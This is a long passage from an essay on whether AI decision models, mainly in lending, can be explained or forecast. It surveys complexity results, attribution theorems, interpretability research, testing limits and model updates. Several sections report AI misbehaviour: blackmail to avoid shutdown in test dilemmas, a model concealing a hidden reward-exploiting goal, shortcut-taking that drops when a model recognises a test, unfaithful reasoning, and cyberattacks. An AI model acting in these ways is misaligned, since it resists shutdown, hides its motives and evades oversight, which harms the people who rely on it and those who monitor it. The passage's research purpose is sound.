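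A set with nothing left to remove is not necessarily the smallest. If the features are also independent, adding them one at a time produces a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For local sets, no such factor exists for networks and ensembles, even when the dataset has a single record. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that, for a single tree with *d* features, no efficient method can guarantee a reason within a factor of *d*^(1−*α*) of the shortest, for any *α* above zero, unless P = NP. Listing all *d* features is already within a factor of *d*, so in the worst case an efficient method can guarantee little better than that.

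A fixed dataset covers a tiny part of the inputs a model might receive, and an explanation fitted to it may miss how the model behaves elsewhere. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't rely on a fixed dataset. The features must be independent, each must take one of at most *c* values, every value must have some chance of occurring, and the algorithm must be able to run the model on any input. Given a limit of *k* features, the algorithm finds a set whose disagreement rate is within a chosen margin *η* of the best possible, with any desired confidence. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of features and with (*ck*/*η*)^*k*, so it is exponential only in the length of the explanation. Under the same kind of distribution, finding the best set of *k* features for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees.

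The proof rewrites the model as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on a particular group of features. If the model's outputs are coded as +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1. The disagreement rate for a set *K* is then ½(1 − *W*), where *W* is the total squared weight of the functions that use only features in *K*. Because the squared weights add up to 1, only a limited number of weights can be large. The algorithm finds the large weights, discards features with little influence, and tries every combination of the rest.

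Koriche and Bounia tested the method on neural networks trained on nine real datasets, after converting the 8 to 20 features in each into yes/no tests. The method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, while a simple method that adds one feature at a time found it in 211. Even the simple method was never more than 1.8 percentage points from the optimum in these runs. But it failed badly on artificial models whose decision depends on whether an even or odd number of certain features hold, because none of those features helps on its own.

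The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The experiments used a margin of 35 percentage points, which is wide given that even an empty set has a disagreement rate of at most 50%. Runs with five features took between 4 and 41 minutes on the datasets reported in detail. With about 60 inputs, runs took hours and the theory no longer guaranteed anything.

For a network trained on German credit data, the best three tests were whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100 marks. Two applicants who match on all three still get different decisions 24.7% of the time. By the relation above, a table built on these tests can have a fidelity of between 75% and 88%, and no table built on any other three can exceed 88%. Even the best three tests therefore do not predict this model very well. An efficient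 search cannot help a lender whose model has no short and accurate description of this kind.

### What a local explanation rules out

Most explanation software is local, meaning that it explains one decision at a time, so an applicant has to infer from one decision how the model would treat other cases, such as her own file next year. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to determine whether she can make that inference.

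The framework starts with every function the model might be, given what the applicant knows about it, which may be only that it is a decision tree. Her own result rules out every function that would have given her a different result. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces what the model could do on a random sample of other cases. If it is uninformative, then for essentially any finite list of other applicants, every pattern of decisions possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

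The simplest example is a gradient explanation, which shows the applicant how steeply her score rises or falls with each feature at her present position. If she knows that the model is linear, her score and the slopes determine the entire function. But if the function can deviate even very slightly from linear, a tiny wiggle can give it any slope at her position, so the slopes no longer rule out anything about other people's scores.

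The proofs for other methods use the same idea. They start with any function that fits the listed cases and change it in regions small enough to contain none of those cases, until it produces the required explanation. The table gives the main results, including those for anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €2,000 and debts above €10,000", reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

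| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the applicant knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |

SHAP is also uninformative for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. People can read an additive model when the lender publishes its curves, but one set of SHAP values can't replace those curves.

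These results are theorems about exactly computed explanations of models that use tabular data. Günther and colleagues also propose a broader informal conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. They prove one version of it for particular methods and classes of functions, using their own definition of "useful".

The negative results do not cover all local explanations. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, because it fixes the decision throughout a region. A counterfactual explanation that is guaranteed to give the nearest case with a different decision is also informative, because every closer case must have the same decision as the applicant. But these guarantees require a lot of computation. An anchor without exceptions is in effect a sufficient reason, and Barceló and colleagues showed that, for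 neural networks, it is computationally hard to check a sufficient reason or to find the smallest change that reverses a decision.

Being informative is also a weak requirement, which Günther and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. SHAP counts as informative if an applicant knows that a tree is at most 20 levels deep, but the proof relies on samples of more than 2²⁰ cases, about a million, so she may learn almost nothing about the few cases she cares about.

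*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes one remedy, which is to attach to each explanation the conditions under which it holds. In the paper's example, a refused applicant is told that savings of more than 100 marks would get her the loan as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job might change the result. The lender has to work out these facts from the model, because the original explanation does not contain them.

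### Attributions and changes to an input

An attribution can be correct by its own definition without showing an applicant what will happen if she changes something. Suppose two lenders consider her existing credit, *x*, measured in units of €10,000. It adds *f(x)* = 0.75*x*² − *x* to her score at the first lender and *g(x)* = −0.25*x* at the second. She has €10,000, so *x* = 1, and both lenders compare her with someone who has none.

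| Existing credit | First lender, *f(x)* | Second lender, *g(x)* |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0 |
| €8,000 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| €10,000 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| €12,000 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

SHAP gives her existing credit an attribution of −0.25 at both lenders. This is correct, because the credit moves her score by exactly that amount from the comparison person's. Paying off €2,000 would lower her score at the first lender and raise it at the second, but she cannot tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with.

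Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a comparison group. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a comparison case to the applicant.

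The theorem assumes that some of the comparison group lies outside the range of changes she is considering, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a function made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near her present position. The proof fixes the behaviour nearby and adjusts the function's slope further away until the average score of the comparison group produces the desired attribution. So no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at identifying whether she should raise or lower a feature.

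This guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, so attributions might work better on trained models in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways, starting with a very simple family of functions, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve. Under their conditions on the comparison group, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

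They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effect with close to chance accuracy in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on slopes near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. All of these methods give the right answer for linear models.

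Running the model on changed inputs is more reliable. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output changes at a limited rate, and ask whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant also usually has no access to the model, though the lender could run the test for her.

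Attributions have a separate problem when features overlap, as income and rent often do. Two equally accurate models may rank those features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then differ between them, and a ranking that is the same for both will be wrong about one of them unless it leaves the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this to prove, in four lines checked with the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Someone who looks only at one fixed model can avoid the problem by giving up stability.

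### Whether local explanations add up to a global one

Local explanations add up to a global one in one strict sense. Suppose a lender lists, for every possible applicant, all the sets of features that could change the lender's decision. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2024 that the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every set on the list is the smallest global sufficient reason. But with thirty yes/no inputs, the list has to cover 1.07 billion types of applicant. The result is also only a set of features that sometimes matter, without the rule that connects them to decisions.

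A partial collection of explanations can be much less informative. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, including gradients, SHAP values, and non-overlapping anchors that have exceptions. If there is no limit on the model's complexity, it can always behave differently between the explained cases. Adding SHAP explanations to a thousand known decisions then does not further narrow down how the model might treat a new list of applicants.

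That theorem concerns what can be excluded with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open what many explanations make probable. Random sampling can measure how accurate a rule is on average, however complex the model is. Suppose a lender studies its local explanations and writes down a forecasting rule before testing it on 10,000 randomly chosen applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, the measured fidelity will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence. The evidence for the rule comes from this test, not from the explanations that suggested it. The guarantee covers only the average, not each group or applicant.

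### From classes of models to one lender's model

None of these theorems proves that a particular deployed model is unpredictable. When a problem is NP-complete for decision trees, some trees are hard to explain, but the lender's own tree may be easy. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and suggest looking for the characteristics that make a model difficult in practice. Size is an obvious one, since a model with 20 yes/no inputs has only 1,048,576 possible cases and a computer can run it on all of them, as Koriche and Bounia did to score their explanations.

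The results on attribution and informativeness likewise depend on what the reader knows. They apply to someone who has an explanation but knows only the general kind of model that produced it. A lender can examine the model directly, and if it has checked that the score never falls as income rises, it can tell applicants so.

Showing that a particular model is hard to explain briefly requires measurements on that model. The German credit network is one example, because no table built on three yes/no tests can predict more than 88% of its decisions when the features vary independently. A short explanation in another form might still be more accurate. For example, a scorecard that gives points for all 20 tests would fit on a page.

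## What the study of neural networks' inner workings adds

Scorecards and tables describe a network from the outside, by matching its inputs to its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal steps lead to an output. If they could write those steps down, a reader might follow them for a new case and predict the result. Most of this work concerns large language models, which generate text. A lender might use one to read the letters and bank statements that come with an application.

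### From activations to attribution graphs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its activations. A series of layers then updates these lists. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. Between the attention layers are MLP layers, which process each list separately using many simple units called neurons. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability.

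Single neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the MLPs with a much larger set of units. Researchers call these units features, but they are parts of the network and not items on an application form. Each internal feature computes a weighted sum of the activations at its layer and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. Training minimises

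Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* × (penalty for active features).

Here *y* is the true output of an MLP layer, *ŷ* is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and the sum runs over all layers. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps few features active on any one token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, an average of 235 of which were active per token.

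Researchers then label the features by reading passages that activate them. For example, they label a feature "Texas" if it responds to text about Texas. The labels can be wrong even in simple domains. In arithmetic, the team could check features against every sum of two numbers below 100. They found that a feature they thought represented any sum ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

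The next step is to link the features active on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. This makes the direct influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* a simple product, *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. Feature *t* is active only if the influences on it add up to more than its threshold. The features and influences form an attribution graph that leads from the prompt to the output. A group of linked features that does a recognisable job is called a circuit. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

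### Changing Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or identified the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and both groups promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

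The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, the researchers changed features inside the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the "California" features. When they activated these in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

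The hypothesis correctly implied this result, but the result concerns an altered network. Anyone who knows some geography and knows that the model usually gets such questions right can predict, without a graph, that the ordinary model will answer "Austin". A circuit helps a forecaster more when the model does something that a competent person would not.

Predictions about altered networks also fail sometimes. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

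### How much of the computation these accounts cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The model, Haiku, sometimes selects a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

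Ameisen and colleagues measured what the transcoder misses, both in Haiku and in a small research model with 18 layers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the transcoder version and the original favour the same next token (small model) | 50% |
| Error in reconstructing the MLPs' output (small model) | 11.5% |
| Error in reconstructing the MLPs' output (Haiku) | 21.7% |
| Share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from identified features or the prompt (one example graph) | 80% |
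| Share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt (same graph) | 61% |

The first figure measures fidelity, and it is far below the roughly 95% that surrogates achieved for networks trained on tabular data. Matching a language model is harder because its next token can be any of many thousands. The researchers also used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

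When researchers study one prompt, they fill the gaps in their explanation with "error nodes", which restore the model's exact output but have no interpretation. These nodes are most common where a forecaster most needs help. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

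Fixing the attention patterns can also leave the reason for an answer out of the graph. Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and chose B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model recognised the right year. A lender that asks a language model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" could likewise get a graph that traces the word "refuse" but omits the reason for it.

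### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph is a local explanation that researchers can draw only after running the model on the prompt. Until then, they do not know which features will be active or where attention will go. The next prompt may involve different features even if the answer is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

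A global account needs connections that hold for every prompt. The transcoder has fixed weights between its features, but some strong weights link features that are never active together in real text. Weighting each link by how often its two features are active together removes many of these meaningless links, but it can also hide important ones, such as a link through which one feature reliably switches another off. The fixed weights also leave out everything that attention carries. Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections rather difficult to understand.

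The researchers had more success with a narrow task, Haiku's addition of two-digit numbers. There are only 10,000 such prompts, so they could plot exactly which pairs of numbers activate each feature. Most of the connections between these features made sense. Anyone could check an account like this against all 10,000 sums before a user asks Haiku for any of them.

In preliminary work reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Haiku on a less regular set of 129 two-choice questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1% (67 wrong answers). They identified a single feature, associated with refusal, that kept attention away from the correct option. Counteracting it raised accuracy to 93% (nine wrong answers). One mechanism therefore explains most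 of the errors across a class of prompts. To forecast the errors, though, the researchers would also have to tell from the wording alone which 67 questions the model would get wrong.

A circuit would serve as a global ex-ante explanation only if a reader could use it to work out which features a new text will activate and what output those features will produce together. Length alone makes this unrealistic for a whole model. Ten-word labels for 30 million features would take 300 million words, without describing any of the connections between the features. An applicant would still have to run the network to find out which labels apply to her letter.

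### What laboratories use these tools for in 2026

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from the goal of complete understanding. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

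One reason Lindsey gives is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it will do. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates past incidents, such as cyberattacks that Claude models carried out on real systems.

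New tools make activations easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that loses too much information produces a poor reconstruction, so training makes the descriptions more informative, although it doesn't directly reward truthfulness. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved "lens" that translates activations at intermediate layers into the concepts they represent.

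A monitor using these tools may detect a harmful plan before the model acts on it. But the activations exist only once the model has received its input, so someone planning next year's loan application cannot use them.

### Forecasting from a model's training

Developers choose how to train a model, so they might predict its behaviour from the training without examining its inner workings. This works only if they know how far the effects of training extend. Lindsey writes that alignment training, meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

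*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which training carries over to new situations. It used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also contained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

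A much smaller dataset of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice worked equally well. It had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

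Training on cases similar to the test dilemmas improved the score on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in situations unlike the training cases it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A good test score would have helped forecast behavior in a wide range of situations before the training, but afterwards it helped forecast little beyond the dilemmas themselves.

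Some fixes generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical final training can end up with different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand, so someone who knows only the last stage of training cannot tell which values will result.

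### Forecasting by testing

Developers can also predict a model's behaviour without understanding its causes, by testing it on sample cases and assuming that it will behave similarly in use. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on such evidence. Experts would verify and certify what a system does instead of explaining its decisions afterwards.

Testing works well for common behaviour and much less well for rare failures. Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

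(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a lender tests a model on 3,000 applications and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. At that rate, 200,000 applications a year would produce 200 serious errors. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the same test would find no serious errors 74% of the time, and the lender would face about 20 a year. To rule out rates above one in a million, the lender would need three million trials without a serious error.

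The trials also have to be independent. If the lender writes 50 applications and words each one 60 ways, it has 3,000 results. But if the wording never matters, it has only 50 trials, and the limit rises to about 6%. The sample must also resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real applicants belong to a group that the tests left out. The clean record gives no information about them, so the overall error rate could be as high as 2.1%. Changing the model after the test can also make the result obsolete.

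### When a model recognises a test

Predicting a model's behaviour from tests assumes that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. Suspicion of being tested appears more often in the output of Claude Mythos 5.2 than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

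Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation descriptions in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic combined interpretability tools with a judge that scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to correct the results.

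A small experiment suggests that the correction can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

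The result comes from one task and one sentence, which peralice chose because it seemed likely to have an effect. But if a developer had included that sentence in every test but users left it out, the forecast would have been almost five times too low. More of the same tests would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

Readings of a model's activations can help identify tests that deserve less weight. Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean trials and discards the 43% in which awareness of a test seems to have influenced a choice. With the remaining 1,710 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.18%. The correction is modest, but it assumes that the tools catch every affected trial and that the remaining trials resemble real use. If the model recognizes most of the dangerous-looking scenarios as tests, the remaining trials may contain few of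 the situations that matter.

### Forecasts by another model or by the model itself

The most accurate way to predict what a model will do is to run an exact copy of it. If the model is deterministic, this prediction is always right. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a forecaster has to run the copy several times and count how often each result occurs.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had given the hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in the scoring system used to train it. After the model had listed some top law schools, the team sampled 50 continuations. In 42% the model told the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. These counts are enough to predict that the next answer will almost certainly end in one of these odd ways, but explaining why requires knowing about the hidden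 goal. The researchers found features inside the model that represented the supposed biases, and suppressing those features reduced the two endings to 6% and 0%, respectively.

Forecasters can also train a second model to imitate the first, as lenders can with surrogates. The imitation does not need to represent the steps between input and output, and requiring it to be readable can make it less accurate. The transcoder version of the small research model agrees with the original on only half of the test prompts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that single neurons chosen for being interpretable usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

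A predictor also has to do better than always guessing the most common outcome, as was true for the intensive-care network, which mostly predicted survival. The model with the hidden goal adds an unrequested rhyme to a one-line poem about 85% of the time, so someone who always predicts a rhyme will be right that often.

A third option is to ask the model what it would do. Lindsey and colleagues provide some basis for this, having found circuits in Haiku that track whether it knows the answer to a question. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. The model could use the same information to predict whether it can answer.

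A model's account of its reasons is less dependable. When a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, Haiku sometimes worked backwards from that answer and wrote reasoning that led to it. The model with the hidden goal had also been penalised in training for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motives secret when asked. Yet a feature for those biases was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried. When peralice checked Fable 5.2's work, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

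A model's forecast of its own behavior can be accurate even if the reasons it gives are false, just as a classifier can be accurate without giving reasons. People can measure that accuracy by comparing the forecasts with what the model then does, but the result holds only for cases like the ones they tested. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder that reproduced a model perfectly on its training data might compute a different function and fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

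An applicant with access to a good predictor could enter a higher income or a settled bill to see whether the forecast changes. But she would have to guess which changes to try, and each result would apply only to the file she entered.

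## Why an explanation can stop being true

A brochure may describe a lender's model perfectly when an applicant reads it in January but no longer be accurate when they apply in December. By then, different people may be applying, the lender may have retrained the model, and the brochure itself may have changed how borrowers behave.

### New applicants, same model

A distribution shift is a change in the mix of cases a model receives. If the model stays the same, a shift cannot make an exact explanation wrong. The five-item scorecard, for example, gives the right answer for any mix of applicants. But a surrogate's fidelity changes with the mix.

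The surrogate has 97% fidelity for most applicants but only 57% for recent immigrants. If recent immigrants' share of applicants rises from 5% to 20%, its overall fidelity falls from 95% to 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 57% = 89%, even though neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. The 95% figure in the brochure is then out of date.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts California house prices, then measured how closely the surrogate imitated the network. Fidelity held up on the tenth of homes with the highest incomes. On the tenth with the lowest incomes it fell to 0.289, where 1 would be perfect imitation, because the network is highly nonlinear there. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends reporting fidelity for the regions that matter to the explanation's users as well as the average. Explanations can also be designed to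 withstand changes in the data. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) tested this on artificial data by changing the correlations between features. Explanations designed for such changes lost less than 10% of their fidelity, while those from standard methods lost more.

Real data drift too. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and ran it unchanged on four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted, although tests found no change in how the features relate to fraud. Ozechi then replaced each explanation's five top-ranked features with typical values. The resulting change in the detector's score was 9.1% smaller in the last period than in the first. This figure measures how much the named features matter, not how many more forecasts would fail. The feature rankings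 stayed fairly similar across periods, so checking only the rankings would have missed the decline.

### Updates

Providers often respond to a shift by retraining the model on newer data. After that, even an explanation that matched the old model exactly is wrong about every case the new model decides differently.

Suppose an update raises the number of applicants a model judges correctly from 900 to 930 out of 1,000, by correcting 75 old mistakes and making 45 new ones. The new model decides 120 cases differently, so someone who relies on an exact explanation of the old model will correctly predict 88% of the new model's decisions. Even an update that made no new mistakes would change 30 decisions, because a model cannot become more accurate without deciding some cases differently.

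Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a further problem he calls "update opacity", in which even experts who inspect the model cannot say why the current version gives a different output for the same case than an earlier version did. His main example is a doctor who enters identical symptoms and histories for two patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, since new training data can make a model worse on some cases. Ordinary explanation software doesn't help, because it describes only the current version. Hatherley also cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with a model performed worse after an update until they had learned its new behaviour. A doctor who uses the system daily can relearn it, but a loan applicant may encounter the model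 only once in five years, which is too rarely to learn how it behaves.

One objection is that human experts and official guidelines also change without much explanation. Hatherley agrees that this causes trouble, citing doctors' confusion when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But experts can answer questions about why they changed their minds, a little new information rarely transforms their judgement, and each expert affects fewer decisions than a model does. The last point applies less well to a bank's written credit policy, which can affect as many people as a model, but someone at the bank can usually state in a sentence how the policy changed.

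Hatherley considers four remedies.

| Remedy | What it provides | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-factual explanation | An account of why the old version gave one result and the new version another | Only approximates the real change, and may create false confidence |
| Update card | A note with each release on changes in performance, training data and biases | Too general for a single case, and impractical if updates come every other day |
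| Compatible update | A new model that stays right where the old one was right | Smaller gains in accuracy, and someone must know the right answers |
| Interpretable model | Two versions that users can read and compare | Possibly lower accuracy, though researchers dispute this |

Developers measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct outputs that the new model also gets right. In the lending example this is 855 out of 900, or 95%. The measure leaves out the 75 mistakes that the new model corrected, although each correction also makes an old forecast wrong. An applicant needs the share of all decisions that stayed the same, which is 88%. Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice when the stakes are high. They would also suit applicants, who could compare the old and new scorecards line by line.

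An outdated explanation can still be informative. When Ozechi used explanations of the original detector to choose which features to replace, the scores of retrained detectors moved 72% to 77% as far as they did with fresh explanations. Replacing randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect of using the old explanations. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen over the four periods, though this is one dataset and one kind of detector. Training choices also affect how much explanations change. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) reports that explanations changed more after retraining on slightly altered data when the original network had been trained for longer.

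### Equally good models

Some decisions change in an update even though the new model is no better. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) connects these changes to predictive multiplicity, where many models can be about equally accurate and still decide individual cases differently. Training produces one of them, and a different random starting point might have produced another.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) give an example with 100 cases in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. In a loan version of it, people repay if exactly one of two facts is true of them, and each of the four combinations of facts describes 25 people. No scorecard can get all four combinations right, but four different scorecards each get three right, which makes each 75% accurate. Any two of these scorecards disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same decision from all four.

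When two models disagree about a yes/no decision, one of them is wrong. So if the best model has an error rate of *R* and a competitor's is at most *ε* higher, they can disagree about at most 2*R* + *ε* of all cases. Models with similar accuracy can therefore disagree most where outcomes are hard to predict.

Marx and colleagues define a problem's ambiguity as the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model. Its discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that switching to a single competitor could change. For one person, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio:

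*c* = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀),

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of good models that decide yes and no in that person's case. The ratio is 0 if they all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

Most measurements come from predictions of reoffending. Marx et al. and Frohnapfel et al. both used records of American defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) fitted 78 similarly accurate scorecards to records of people released from prisons in Catalonia.

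| Study | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Linear, up to 1 point less accurate than the best | People whose decision some model would change | 44% |
| Marx and colleagues | The same | Decisions that a single switch could change | Over 17% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | 500 decision trees | People about whom the trees are not unanimous | 48% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | Over 2 million decision trees | The same | 52% |
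| Singh and Castillo | 78 scorecards | People about whom the scorecards are not unanimous | About 30% |
| Singh and Castillo | The same | Chance that two random scorecards disagree about a random person | 9% |

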